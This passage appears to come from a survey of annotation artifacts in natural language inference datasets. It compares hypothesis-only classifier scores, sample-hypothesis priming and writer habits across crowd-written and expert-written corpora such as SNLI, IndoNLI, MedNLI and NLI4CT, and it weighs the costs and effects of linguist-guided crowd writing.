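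Individual pairs can be much worse. Given a caption about Muslim worshippers, one writer called them terrorists in the neutral hypothesis. Stereotypes and slurs also appear under entailment and contradiction. A reviewer of the study suggested that some writers may have thought a contradiction should be outrageous.

The word lists are weaker evidence than these pairs. A caption that mentions a woman may also mention a salon, in which case "hairdresser" in the hypothesis comes as much from the caption as from the writer. Some of the associations rest on as few as five pairs, and the study compares the labels by their lists of top words but does not measure how much stronger the stereotypes are under one label than another.

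Stereotypes are a separate problem from label cues. A hypothesis-only classifier can miss them because they link the hypothesis to the premise and not necessarily to the label. Corpus builders can check for them with little extra work by counting which hypothesis words co-occur with "woman", "Asian" or "old" in the premise.

### Copying the sample hypotheses

The sample hypotheses in SNLI's instructions, about the two dogs running through a field, use the same shortcuts. The entailment ("There are animals outdoors") leaves out the number of dogs and uses two words that became cues for entailment across the corpus. The neutral sample adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", as many neutral hypotheses do. The contradiction puts the pets on a couch, and "couch" became a cue for contradiction. The entailment has four words and the neutral sample eight, which matches the tendency in the corpus for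 entailments to be shorter and neutral hypotheses longer. Gururangan and colleagues think the samples probably primed the writers to write similar sentences.

All the writers saw the same samples, so SNLI alone can't show how much the samples influenced them. Someone who had never read the instructions might well call a dog an animal, and a couch is an obvious place to put someone when contradicting a caption set outdoors. Priming also can't explain everything. The sample contradiction contains no negation, yet "nobody" and "no" are among the best cues for contradiction. Williams and colleagues gave MultiNLI's writers different samples for each genre, and those writers also tended to deny the premise and add a reason.

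Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, tested the influence of samples more broadly, using 14 benchmarks, mostly for question answering and none for NLI. For each one, they found the most common wording among the sample questions in the writers' instructions and counted how often it occurred in the finished data. On average, 73% of the samples used that wording, and so did about 60% of the collected questions. In Quoref, a test of working out what pronouns and names refer to, "What is the name" and close variants begin 36% of the samples and nearly 60% of the questions.

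These counts don't prove that the writers were copying. Some of the patterns are as broad as "What is" or "What did", which are common in any set of English questions, and the people who wrote the instructions may simply have chosen typical samples. Parmar and colleagues therefore also ran a small experiment with ten graduate students in language technology. The students wrote five questions for each of two tasks, following instructions with and without samples:

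| | Without samples | With samples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that use "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Distinct patterns in the duration questions | 10 | 4 |
| Coreference questions that use "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |
| Distinct patterns in the coreference questions | 9 | 5 |

There were only ten participants, but the effect is large and in the same direction in both tasks. The participants knew the field, so expertise doesn't seem to protect writers from priming.

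Copying probably does more damage in NLI than in question answering. If everyone starts their questions with "how long", the questions become monotonous, but the wording doesn't reveal the answers. NLI instructions usually give a separate sample for each label, so a writer who imitates all three will reproduce a different pattern under each label, and each pattern becomes a cue. ("Catch" is a cue for neutral even in hypotheses that the language model Llama 2 wrote from SNLI's instructions, as Proebsting and Poliak found.)

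Monotonous data can also leave a model weaker on questions that don't fit the dominant pattern. On DROP, a benchmark that requires arithmetic and counting, a model trained only on questions with the dominant pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the first model did worse on the other questions because they were unfamiliar, not because they were inherently harder. The gaps on the other benchmarks were smaller.

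Parmar and colleagues recommend showing writers a varied set of samples. One way is to keep a growing pool of good examples and show each writer a different random selection. Adding more samples may not help, because in several benchmarks with relatively long lists of samples, writers used the dominant wording even more often than the instructions did. An NLI builder who follows this advice should also vary the method within each label, for instance by including contradictions with and without negation, and both long and short entailments.

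### Habits of individual writers

Some cues could be one person's habits, such as starting every contradiction with "There is no". These cues help a model only if the same person wrote part of the test set. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used BERT to measure this effect on MultiNLI and two question-answering benchmarks, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

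They first added a code identifying its writer to each example. In MultiNLI, the code alone carries almost no information about the label, because every writer writes one hypothesis for each label per premise, so a model can benefit from the code only by learning how a particular person writes hypotheses for each label. They then trained BERT without any examples from five of the less productive writers, tested it on those writers' examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They did this for five such groups in each corpus.

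| | MultiNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Average examples per writer | 1,059 | 65 | 84 |
| Accuracy without writer codes | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with writer codes | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change on unseen writers, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

Giving a model the writer's identity raised accuracy on MultiNLI by only 1.6 points, and the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. When models were tested on examples by writers absent from the training data, accuracy fell for three of the five MultiNLI groups and rose for the other two. On OpenBookQA, it fell sharply for all five groups.

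A model may do worse on unseen writers because it relies on the habits of the writers it trained on, or just because the new writers' examples are harder. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by one of a corpus's five most productive writers, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training data while keeping its size constant. They repeated this for each of the five writers in each corpus. Accuracy should rise quickly if the model needed to learn the writer's habits, but change little if the examples are simply hard. It rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question-answering benchmarks but hardly changed on MultiNLI, so the differences between MultiNLI's writers seem to be mostly differences in difficulty.

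The cues in MultiNLI are probably habits that most of its writers share. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. This is sensible, especially for a small corpus in which a few people write most of the examples, but it won't remove shared habits. If both groups use "never" for contradictions, the word predicts the label just as well after the split.

### Two explanations and what they predict

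So many people may share these habits because they lack skill or care. Crowd writers usually have no training in inference and earn more by working quickly. Poliak and colleagues point out that the protocol neither guides writers towards less obvious examples nor rewards them for writing any. If lack of skill or care is the main cause, experts who do the same task should leave few cues, and a hypothesis-only classifier trained on their examples should score close to the majority baseline. Better screening and pay should also reduce the cues that crowd writers leave.

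The other possibility is that the task leads people to these habits. The writer already knows the label, has only one short text to work from, and must produce a sentence whose label other people will agree with. Dropping a detail, adding one and denying one are natural ways to do that. If so, experts in linguistics would leave similar cues, and only a different task would remove them.

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) supports the second explanation. It used a collection in which crowd writers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote two endings, one coherent and one incoherent. A simple classifier given only one ending, without the story, correctly identified which kind it was 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The incoherent endings were slightly shorter, contained fewer pronouns and used more negative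 words, such as "hates". Since the same person wrote both endings, the difference can't come from better writers having written one kind and worse writers the other.

The same reasoning applies to SNLI and MultiNLI, where one person writes all three hypotheses for a premise. But it doesn't rule out carelessness, because a hurried writer may use a formula for each label where a careful one would not. Schwartz and colleagues also mention COPA, a test of reasoning about causes whose writers were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Their classifier scored only 53.2% on it. This may be partly because COPA has just 1,000 examples, but the result suggests that simple instructions can reduce differences in style.

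Both explanations may be right, for different cues. Neutral hypotheses have to add something and entailments can't, so they will probably still differ somewhat in vagueness and length whoever writes them. But a contradiction doesn't need words like "nobody" or "sleeping". A patient writer could contradict the caption about the dogs by having them run through a shopping mall. Experts might therefore get rid of the negation cue and keep the length cue. A single hypothesis-only score would not show this, so it is better to compare the two groups cue by cue.

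Time pressure complicates the comparison between experts and crowd writers. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) note in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, a study of hypotheses written by physicians, that busy experts also have an incentive to write correct but trivial inferences. If experts in a hurry leave the same cues as crowd writers, the cause could be the task or the hurry. A controlled test would give both groups the same premises, instructions and samples, and pay both for enough time to think.

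## Having experts write the examples

IndoNLI and MedNLI come closest to testing whether cues come from writers' lack of skill or care or from the writing task itself. In IndoNLI, researchers in language technology seem to have left far fewer cues than students did. In MedNLI, a corpus about hospital patients, physicians left nearly as many as SNLI's crowd writers did. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from how the two corpora were tested for cues.

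### Students and researchers in IndoNLI

Mahendra and colleagues had two groups write Indonesian hypotheses. The 27 "lay" writers were computer science students taking classes in language technology, so they knew more about the field than most crowd writers. The five experts were authors of the paper, with at least seven years of experience in the field.

Both groups started with texts from Wikipedia, news and other websites, and wrote six hypotheses for each, two per label. *OCNLI* (2020), which introduces a Chinese corpus, found that asking for several hypotheses per label strengthened the cues, but here both groups had the same quota. The experts also tagged each pair with the linguistic phenomena it involves, such as idioms, negation or numerical reasoning, and tried to spread their pairs over the whole list.

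The table compares the two test sets. XLM-R is a language model trained on text in many languages. The overlap figures are for entailment, contradiction and neutral, in that order.

| | Written by students | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 2,201 | 2,984 |
| Majority baseline | 36.7% | 34.9% |
| XLM-R, hypothesis only | 59.8% | 46.0% |
| XLM-R, both texts | 82.3% | 70.3% |
| People | 85.1% | 89.1% |
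| Jaccard index | 31.8 / 28.6 / 21.1 | 21.1 / 20.8 / 15.1 |
| New-token rate | 16.7 / 25.0 / 37.5 | 30.0 / 28.6 / 46.2 |
| Mean premise length (tokens) | 20.4 | 31.1 |

Without the premises, XLM-R beats the baseline by 23 points on the students' pairs and by 11 on the experts'. Three other models show a similar gap. The experts' pairs are also harder for XLM-R when it is given both texts, although people find them slightly easier. This is desirable in a test, because the labels are clear but the model can't easily use shortcuts to predict them.

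### What else differed between the groups

The experts' premises were longer, partly because almost half of them had more than one sentence, compared with about a sixth of the students'. The difference in length alone could explain the experts' lower Jaccard index. An average student hypothesis has 7.7 words, and if it is an entailment, about 6.4 of them come from the premise. If the premise has 20.4 words, the index is about 30%. If it has 31.1 words, the index for the same hypothesis falls to about 20%, close to the experts' figure.

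The new-token rate is better evidence, since a longer premise would tend to lower it, and the experts' rate is higher for every label. The experts' rates for entailments and contradictions are also nearly equal, compared with an eight-point gap in the students' data. In both groups, neutral hypotheses still have many more new words than the rest.

Premise length doesn't explain why XLM-R did worse on the experts' pairs than on the students'. On pairs with a single-sentence premise, it labeled 82.3% of the students' pairs correctly and 70.9% of the experts', about the same gap as on all pairs.

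The experts' extra task, covering a list of phenomena, is harder to separate from their expertise. A writer who has to cover such a list can't write every contradiction with "not", whatever their training. The students' instruction sheet, by contrast, required some of the premise's keywords in each hypothesis and suggested techniques such as deleting words and adding adjectives or negation words. Students given the experts' list might have left fewer cues too. The experts also knew the research on artifacts and were trying to build a difficult test, which wouldn't be true of most people with linguistic training.

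### The test that is missing

The largest problem is that XLM-R learned only from the students' pairs, so its score on the experts' hypotheses measures how well the students' cues work on them. Mahendra and colleagues acknowledge that if the experts had cues of their own, XLM-R could not have learned them.

Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. They trained XLM-R on MultiNLI pairs machine-translated into Indonesian, using about as many pairs as the students had written. On the students' test, this model scored 76.7%, while one trained on the students' own pairs scored 82.3%. On the experts' test, the model trained on translated pairs did slightly better, scoring 71.1% compared with 70.3%. So any advantage XLM-R got from training on pairs by the same writers who wrote the test disappeared when the test came from different writers.

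XLM-R's errors are consistent with this. On the experts' pairs, its accuracy was 90.1% for neutral but only 56.6% for entailment, while on the students' pairs it was between 81% and 84% for all three labels. The students' pairs with many new words are usually neutral. The experts used new words in their entailments too, so a model that had learned the students' pattern would mistake many of those entailments for neutral pairs.

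To find out whether the experts left fewer cues or merely different ones, someone would have to train and test a classifier on the experts' own hypotheses:

1. Divide the experts' 2,984 pairs into five parts, keeping all hypotheses for a premise together. Train a hypothesis-only classifier on four parts, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every part has served as the test.
2. Do the same with 2,984 student pairs that have the same mix of labels and premise lengths.
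3. Repeat the expert half with one writer's pairs held out each time, to see how much of the score comes from personal habits.

With only about 2,400 training examples, both scores would be low, but they could still be compared with each other. The corpus is public, so the experiment would take little effort.

Until someone runs it, 46.0% is best treated as a minimum. A classifier that had never seen the experts' writing still beat the baseline by 11 points, so the experts must share some of the students' habits. Word counts, which Mahendra and colleagues made separately for each group, confirm this:

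| Word | Label | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tidak* (no, not) | contradiction | 2,319 of 2,905 (80%) | 205 of 329 (62%) |
| *juga* (also) | neutral | 109 of 146 (75%) | 37 of 62 (60%) |
| *banyak* (a lot) | neutral | 291 of 452 (64%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |

The experts used *tidak* about half as often per hypothesis as the students, and less one-sidedly. This is evidence of fewer cues that doesn't depend on any classifier. But 62% is still far above a third. In the experts' data, *tidak* has a z of about 11 on the significance test of Gardner and colleagues, while a z of about 5 was enough to flag a word in SNLI.

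### Physicians following SNLI's procedure

*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) introduced MedNLI. Its premises come from the medical histories in intensive care patients' notes, with names and dates removed. The rules on access to patient data did not allow the use of a crowdsourcing platform, and few crowd writers could have done the work anyway. For example, one premise is that a patient could not speak but seemed to understand well, and the hypothesis is that she had aphasia.

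Four clinicians (two radiologists and two doctors in specialist training) wrote hypotheses for 4,683 premises in six weeks. They followed SNLI's procedure closely, writing one hypothesis per label for each premise, which produced 14,049 pairs.

Romanov and Shivade then took the hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues had used on the crowd-written corpora and ran it on MedNLI. It scored 61.9, compared with 67.0 on SNLI and 53.9 on MultiNLI. (The scores are F1, averaged so that it equals accuracy here.) Random guessing would score about 33 on all three.

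The comparison probably understates the cues the physicians left, because the classifier had only 11,232 MedNLI pairs to learn from, a small fraction of what SNLI and MultiNLI offer, and small training sets usually lower such scores. Two other differences may have raised the score. The same four people wrote the training and test pairs, so the classifier could also use their personal habits, and hospital notes cover a narrower range of subjects than MultiNLI's ten genres. The physicians clearly left cues, but we can't tell from these figures whether they left more than MultiNLI's crowd writers did.

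### Which cues the physicians left

Herlihy and Rudinger repeated the test with fastText, got 62.6% on the test set, and looked for the cues. They first merged medical terms of several words into single units, so that "normal heart rhythm" counts as one word, then ranked words by smoothed PMI. The cues resemble the sample hypotheses in the clinicians' instructions, all written for the premise "Patient has type II diabetes":

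| Label | Sample in the instructions | Cues in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Patient suffers from a chronic condition | general terms ("comorbidities", "steroid medication"), hedges ("possible", "high risk") |
| Neutral | Patient has hypertension | common conditions and habits ("obesity", "joint pain", "smoking") |
| Contradiction | The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications | good health ("normal vision", "normal heart rhythm"), denial ("no treatment") |

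As with SNLI, it isn't clear whether the samples primed the writers. "Comorbidities" is a general term that can replace more specific ones, like "animals" in SNLI. A hypothesis that the patient has a normal heart rhythm can contradict many premises about patients in intensive care, just as a hypothesis that a man is sleeping can contradict many premises in SNLI.

None of the top 15 cues for any label occurs in more than 0.42% of that label's training hypotheses, or about 16 sentences. They are rare partly because the merging divides the occurrences of "normal" among "normal vision", "normal creatinine" and other phrases. A classifier given separate words can learn "normal" once and apply it to all of these phrases.

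fastText correctly classified 73% of contradictions, 61% of neutral hypotheses and 54% of entailments. It often confused the last two, perhaps because both tend to mention common conditions in general terms.

Herlihy and Rudinger then brought the premises back in to test three suspected habits. They used an index of medical terms to find pairs that fit each one, and checked how those pairs were distributed over the labels:

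- Replacing a specific term with a broader one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic". Of the pairs that fit, 45.2% were entailments.
- Naming a likely cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient in a confused state. Here 57.8% were neutral.
- Declaring that everything is fine. Here 83.8% were contradictions.

All three differ from an even split by far more than chance would explain. But the first is a weak cue, only 12 percentage points above one third, while the last is about as strong as "sleeping" in SNLI.

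The physicians' hypotheses lack SNLI's length cue. Their median length is five tokens under every label, whereas neutral hypotheses in SNLI are noticeably longer than entailments. The neutral sample in the instructions suggests why. SNLI's writers usually kept the scene and added a detail to it, but a physician could simply name another condition, which takes no more words than an entailment. The physicians kept negation and dropped the difference in length, though one might have expected the reverse. The length cue therefore isn't inevitable, even under SNLI's procedure.

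### Easy and difficult pairs in MedNLI

To see how much the cues matter, Herlihy and Rudinger split the corpus with AFLite, a filtering algorithm that looks for pairs a simple classifier can label:

1. Represent each example as the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture how words are used, here learned from hospital notes.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on different random samples of 5,620 pairs, and have each one label the pairs outside its sample.
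3. For every pair, compute how often these classifiers got it right.
4. Move up to 500 of the pairs with scores above 75% to the easy part, and start again with the rest. Stop when fewer than 500 qualify or fewer than 5,620 remain. What remains is the difficult part.

They did this once with hypotheses alone and once with premises and hypotheses together, which gave two different splits. They then tested fastText classifiers trained on the ordinary training set:

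| Test pairs | Hypothesis only: majority | Hypothesis only: fastText | Both texts: majority | Both texts: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 63% | 33% | 51% |
| Easy | 35% | 65% | 48% | 55% |
| Difficult | 37% | 40% | 37% | 40% |

On the difficult pairs, fastText is barely better than the majority baseline. This was almost guaranteed, since AFLite picked those pairs because similar classifiers had failed on them. The result shows that the split works, but it shows little about how much a capable NLI model relies on cues. fastText isn't such a model, and it does worse with the premise than without it because it treats the two texts as a single set of words and can't compare them. InferSent scored 73.5% with both texts in Romanov and Shivade's experiments, but nobody in either study tested it separately on the difficult pairs and the rest.

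The sizes of the easy and difficult parts are also puzzling. If fastText gets 65% on easy pairs, 40% on difficult ones and 63% overall, about nine tenths of the test pairs must be easy. But the stopping rule should leave more than a third of the corpus in the difficult part, so it's worth counting the pairs in each part before using the published split.

### Why the two cases seem to disagree

The classifier for MedNLI was trained on the physicians' own hypotheses. The one for IndoNLI's expert pairs wasn't trained on the experts' hypotheses, so it could miss artifacts particular to their writing. A classifier trained on SNLI's photo captions would probably have found few cues in MedNLI either, since captions don't use clinical terms like "creatinine". *GLUE* (2018) tested its diagnostic set, a collection of examples hand-picked to cover particular phenomena, in the same way. Hypothesis-only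 classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on it, and the paper concluded that the set has no such artifacts, but the scores show only that it doesn't share those of SNLI or MultiNLI.

The writing tasks also differed. The physicians had the standard task, with a sample for each label and no reason to vary their methods, while IndoNLI's experts had to vary theirs. The physicians were also experts in medicine, which doesn't imply knowing how artifacts get into NLI corpora. MedNLI is good evidence that subject expertise doesn't prevent artifacts when the task stays the same. IndoNLI suggests that people who know about artifacts and have a varied list of phenomena to cover can reduce them, though it can't show whether the knowledge or the list was responsible.

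### Other corpora written by experts

Three more expert-written corpora have published hypothesis-only scores, and in all three the classifier learned from the same corpus it was tested on.

Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) relied on four specialists to build *NLI4CT*, a corpus about breast cancer trials. One of the specialists wrote most of the statements. The writer first composed a true statement about a trial report, then rewrote it into a false one, keeping its style and length. The corpus has no neutral label. BERT reached 60.6% accuracy from the statements alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

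Jullien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the corpus has minimal artifacts, because BERT's F1 of 0.626 is below the 0.66 that comes from always answering "entailment". But that strategy gets a high F1 because it finds every entailment, even though only half its answers are right. Accuracy is the fairer measure here, and a 10-point lead on 500 test items is unlikely to be chance, though it is slightly inflated because it is the best result from several saved versions of the model. No model they tested got above 64.2%, even with the trial reports.

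Kovatchev and Taulé (2022) had linguistics students write Spanish hypotheses for *InferES*. For a premise, each student wrote either two true sentences or two false ones, one affirmative and one negated, with little word overlap. Without the premises, a Spanish BERT scored 42.3% and a multilingual BERT scored 38.8%, against a baseline of 36.8%.

When each corpus is scored by the best classifier tried on it, InferES has the lowest score of the expert-written corpora here that had a proper within-corpus test. The writers' training is only one possible reason. Another is the negation rule, which stops "no" from predicting a label. A third is that a program made about three quarters of the neutral pairs by recombining existing sentences, so the same hypothesis could appear as an entailment with one premise and as neutral with another.

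The third corpus, ConTRoL, consists of questions from reasoning tests for police recruits, medical applicants and job candidates. In *Natural Language Inference in Context*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) turned the original answers ("true", "false" and "cannot say") into the three NLI labels. BERT scored 36.1% from the hypotheses alone, BART 43.4% and Longformer, a model for long texts, 44.2%. Liu, Cui and colleagues credit the expert question writers with keeping the corpus free of significant bias. That is too generous, because Longformer scored only 49.9% with the passages, which average 452 words, and could reach most of that accuracy from the hypotheses alone.

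The last column of the table gives the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier removes.

| Writers | Task | Classifier learned from | Baseline | Hypothesis only | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoNLI: 27 computer science students | two hypotheses per label | the same students | 36.7% | 59.8% | 36% |
| IndoNLI: 5 language technology researchers | the same, covering listed phenomena | the students | 34.9% | 46.0% | 17% |
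| MedNLI: 4 clinicians | one hypothesis per label | the same clinicians | 33.3% | 61.9% | 43% |
| NLI4CT: 4 clinical trial specialists | a true statement, then a false rewrite | the same specialists | 50% | 60.6% | 21% |
| InferES: linguistics students | true or false sentences, half negated; most neutrals re-paired | the same corpus | 36.8% | 42.3% | 9% |
| ConTRoL: exam writers | reasoning tests for people | the same corpus | about 33% | 44.2% | 16% |

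The classifiers and amounts of training data differ across this table, so small gaps between scores are not meaningful. For comparison, *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports hypothesis-only scores of 70.9% for SNLI and 64.2% for MultiNLI from T5-XXL, a much larger model than any in the table. MedNLI is the only corpus whose experts did SNLI's task unchanged, and it has the most cues. The others all changed the task in some way, and no study gave experts and crowd writers the same changed task.

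For some recent corpora, people with relevant knowledge checked the examples instead of writing them. For *BNLI* (2025), five linguists reviewed 26,655 Bengali pairs that other people had written, and the final corpus has 23,067. For *SEA-NLI*, native speakers checked pairs written by GPT-5.2 and changed about 9% of the labels. Such reviews improve grammar and labels, but like any relabelling, they can't detect cues that give away the label.

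### What expertise buys apart from fewer cues

The experts in IndoNLI wrote pairs with clearer labels. The majority label matched the writer's for 94.0% of their pairs, compared with 90.6% of the students' validated pairs, and 0.8% had no majority label, compared with 2.0%. Experts also checked the expert pairs, so better checking may explain part of the difference. The human scores in the first table avoid this problem because they come from three native speakers who took no part in building the corpus. These speakers agreed with the official labels on 89.1% of the experts' pairs and 85.1% of the students'. With samples of 650 and 450 pairs, a gap of that size could just about be due to chance.

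Experts can also write examples for particular kinds of inference and tag them by kind, which makes a test more informative. Mahendra and colleagues had a second expert review the tags on 650 pairs, covering 15 phenomena. XLM-R got about 81% right when the inference depended on words like "and" or "or", but only 58% when it involved numbers or spatial relations. The labels can still be unbalanced within a phenomenon. The pairs about numbers are spread evenly over the labels, but 55 of the 75 pairs with negation are contradictions.

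In specialised fields, the main benefit of expert writers is that they make the corpus possible. The corpus can also be useful for training. Romanov and Shivade trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on MedNLI, where it scored 24 points lower than after training on MedNLI's 11,232 pairs. Some of this gap must come from medical vocabulary and some from cues in the physicians' writing, which only the model trained on MedNLI could learn. The gap doesn't show that experts write better training data than crowd writers on subjects that both understand. IndoNLI can't show this either, because all its expert-written pairs are in the test set.

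### What it costs

Specialists spent about 260 hours on NLI4CT's 2,400 statements, or six and a half minutes each, including the time to mark the evidence in the trial report. Jullien and colleagues attribute the corpus's small size to the cost of expert work, and warn that the training set may be too small for large models. The test set has only 500 items, so a model's score has a margin of error of about four points either way.

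When experts are expensive, dataset builders may check labels less. Each pair in MedNLI has only the label its writer intended, because there was no time or money to collect more. In a pilot on 552 pairs, a second clinician's labels agreed with the writer's reasonably well (kappa 0.78), and most disagreements were about whether something was definitely or only possibly true. The test set probably has a similar share of debatable labels.

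IndoNLI's procedure for checking labels reduces the number of annotations needed. Two people label each pair, and if both agree with the writer, the label stands, since two more votes couldn't overturn it. Only disputed pairs go to a third person and, if necessary, a fourth. The expert pairs took 9,814 labels, counting the writers' own, instead of the 15,040 needed to collect five for every pair.

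Expert corpora also tend to have very few authors. MedNLI had four, IndoNLI's expert set five, and NLI4CT mostly one. One writer's habit would have little effect on SNLI, which had 2,500 contributors, but it can affect a quarter of a corpus written by four people. Having so few writers also makes it hard to use different ones for the training and test sets. Holding out one of four writers removes a quarter of the data from training, and a corpus with only one writer can't be split this way.

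## Having experts direct the writers

Experts can shape more examples in the same amount of time if they tell crowd writers what to change instead of writing the examples themselves. Parrish and colleagues tested this approach by comparing three groups of crowd writers, who all did MultiNLI's writing task over the same five weeks. One group worked without guidance, a second followed rules that linguists revised every week, and the third followed the same rules and could also talk to the linguists on Slack.

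The researchers gave a writing test to 155 workers on Mechanical Turk, read the answers of the 145 who wanted more work, and rejected 24. They divided the other 121 into three groups of similar skill, in which 37, 30 and 32 people took part. The assignment wasn't quite random, because the three people who didn't want to use a chatroom could join only the first two groups. All the premises came from *Slate*, an online magazine that also supplied one of MultiNLI's genres.

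### One round of guided writing

Each group wrote about 3,500 hypotheses a week. The first week was the same for everyone. After that, a round in the guided groups had four steps:

1. Five researchers with graduate training in syntax and semantics examined what the group had written so far. They trained RoBERTa on the pairs and tested it on HANS and on GLUE's diagnostic set. They also trained it on the hypotheses alone, calculated the PMI between words and labels, and read through the data.
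2. They picked five to seven words with a high PMI for some label and banned writers from using them under that label. The ban applied to every task.
3. They looked for kinds of sentences that the data lacked and offered them as optional challenges. Each task came with one challenge, chosen at random, and a bonus of 5 to 10 cents for each hypothesis that attempted it.
4. The group wrote its hypotheses and then labelled 500 of the new pairs, with four votes for each pair besides the writer's own. The same people also checked whether a hypothesis met its challenge. If more than half of a writer's attempts failed, the researchers got in touch to explain the mistakes.

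The 500 checked pairs became test data and the other 3,000 training data. By the last week, the ban covered these words:

| Label | Banned words |
|---|---|
| Entailment | there, can, may, might, some, people |
| Neutral | often, several, many, most, some, other, will |
| Contradiction | any, never, no, nothing, not, only, always, all |

One of the twelve challenges set over the five weeks asked writers to use a word that the linguists had banned under a different label. For the premise that inflation is "a deadly poison, not a useful medicine", one writer wrote the entailment "Inflation is not supposed to be a useful medicine". This works against "not" as a cue for contradiction, because it puts the word in a hypothesis that isn't a contradiction. The table shows how often writers attempted this challenge and five others.

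| Challenge | Rounds | Attempted, no chatroom | Attempted, with chatroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a word banned under another label | 2 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| Reverse the order of two noun phrases from the premise | 2, 3 | 36.7% | 29.4% |
| Refer to two points in time | 2 | 34.1% | 10.0% |
| Rely on background knowledge | 2, 4 | 32.9% | 15.9% |
| Use none of the premise's content words | 4, 5 | 29.2% | 22.3% |
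| Use only the premise's content words | 4, 5 | 21.8% | 30.4% |

The linguists also compared the lengths of the hypotheses, but length didn't differ by label in any group, so they never had to act on it. MedNLI also lacked the length cue found in SNLI.

### Effect on the cues

| | No guidance | Guidance | Guidance and chatroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's label confirmed | 93.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
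| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, similar to kappa) | 0.709 | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| Overlap-only classifier, points above majority baseline | 9.52 | 8.06 | 6.88 |
| Challenges attempted | – | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Linguists' hours per week | 1 | 10–12 | 18–22 |
| Added cost per example, including linguists | – | 31.2% | 58.5% |

A hypothesis-only RoBERTa was more accurate after five rounds than after one in all three groups, as expected with five times as much training data. It improved less in the guided groups (p = 0.049), but after five rounds it still beat the majority baseline in every group.

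A p-value of 0.049 means that if guidance had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one experiment in twenty. That is weak evidence, and it may be weaker than it looks. To estimate how much the scores vary, Parrish and colleagues trained ten models for each group and round, leaving out a different tenth of the training data each time. Any two of these models share eight ninths of their training data, so their scores vary less than they would across ten separately collected corpora. If the significance test treated the models as independent, the true p-value is higher. Each condition also had only one group of writers, so a few productive people with unusual habits could shift a group's result.

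Two other results support this finding. The average PMI between words and labels rose in the unguided group and fell in both guided ones (p = 0.022 for the difference). When the researchers repeated the hypothesis-only test with a RoBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI, the p-value was below 0.001. But both results come from the same hypotheses, written by the same people. The linguists also used PMI to choose the banned words, so PMI fell partly because the writers avoided those words. We can be fairly confident that these guided groups left weaker cues than this unguided group, but less confident that another team would see the same effect with other writers.

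The overlap-only classifier used only the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. Its margins fit the same pattern, but the study reports no significance test for them. Each group had only about 2,500 checked pairs. If the researchers tested the classifier on those pairs, the 1.5-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, and the 2.6-point difference between the first and third would be of borderline significance.

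### Harder tests, but no better training data

Models trained and tested on a guided group's pairs scored about 5 points lower than models trained and tested on the unguided group's. Lower accuracy is an improvement only if the labels are correct, and people agreed somewhat less about the guided pairs. Nobody checked the training pairs, so the guided training sets probably contain more wrong labels, which could lower a model's accuracy. Wrong training labels can't fully explain the gap, though, because a RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI also did worse on the guided test pairs.

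The test pairs themselves must therefore be harder, though perhaps partly because more of them are debatable. The researchers dropped pairs without a majority label but kept those with a three-to-two vote. Having new people label a sample of the test pairs, as IndoNLI's builders did, would show how much of the 5 points comes from debatable labels.

The training results are mixed. In rounds 4 and 5, after the linguists introduced the two challenges about content words, models trained on the guided data did better on two of the three kinds of non-entailed HANS examples, lexical overlap and subsequence. These gains were statistically significant only for the RoBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI. They are also weaker evidence than gains on a fresh test would be, because the linguists checked HANS after every round and adjusted the task in response. Scores on GLUE's diagnostic set didn't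 differ reliably between the groups.

Parrish and colleagues kept ANLI and the mismatched half of MultiNLI out of the weekly checks and tested on them only at the end. Guidance made no reliable difference to accuracy on either. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues had similarly found that changing the writing task weakened the cues but did not produce better training data. Both studies used small training sets, with about 15,000 pairs per group in Parrish and colleagues' study, so they can't rule out a benefit at the scale of SNLI.

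### What the guidance cost

The unguided group's examples cost 37.8 cents each, including an hour a week of a linguist's time at $40 an hour. The cost rose to about 50 cents with guidance and about 60 cents with the chatroom. Almost all of the increase went to paying the linguists. Excluding their pay, guidance raised the cost by 4.1%.

The experts' hours depend mostly on the number of rounds and much less on the number of examples. If each round had produced 35,000 pairs instead of 3,500 and the analysis had taken the same time, guidance would have added about 7% to the cost instead of 31%. Even at the smaller scale, the linguists in the group without a chatroom spent only 10 to 12 seconds per example, far less than NLI4CT's specialists spent writing each of theirs.

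The bonuses may have been too low. In a survey, more than half of the guided writers said they would have attempted more challenges for more money, and Parrish and colleagues recommend a bonus of at least 15% of the base pay. The extra rules didn't discourage the writers. About 86% of the guided writers enjoyed the task more than typical work on the platform, compared with 68% of the unguided ones.

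The chatroom nearly doubled the linguists' hours and had no measurable benefit. Only about half of the group used it, although members could earn up to $10 a round for taking part, and the number of active users fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. The other guided group also got individual feedback, by email, so the experiment compares two ways of delivering feedback and provides little evidence about whether feedback is useful.

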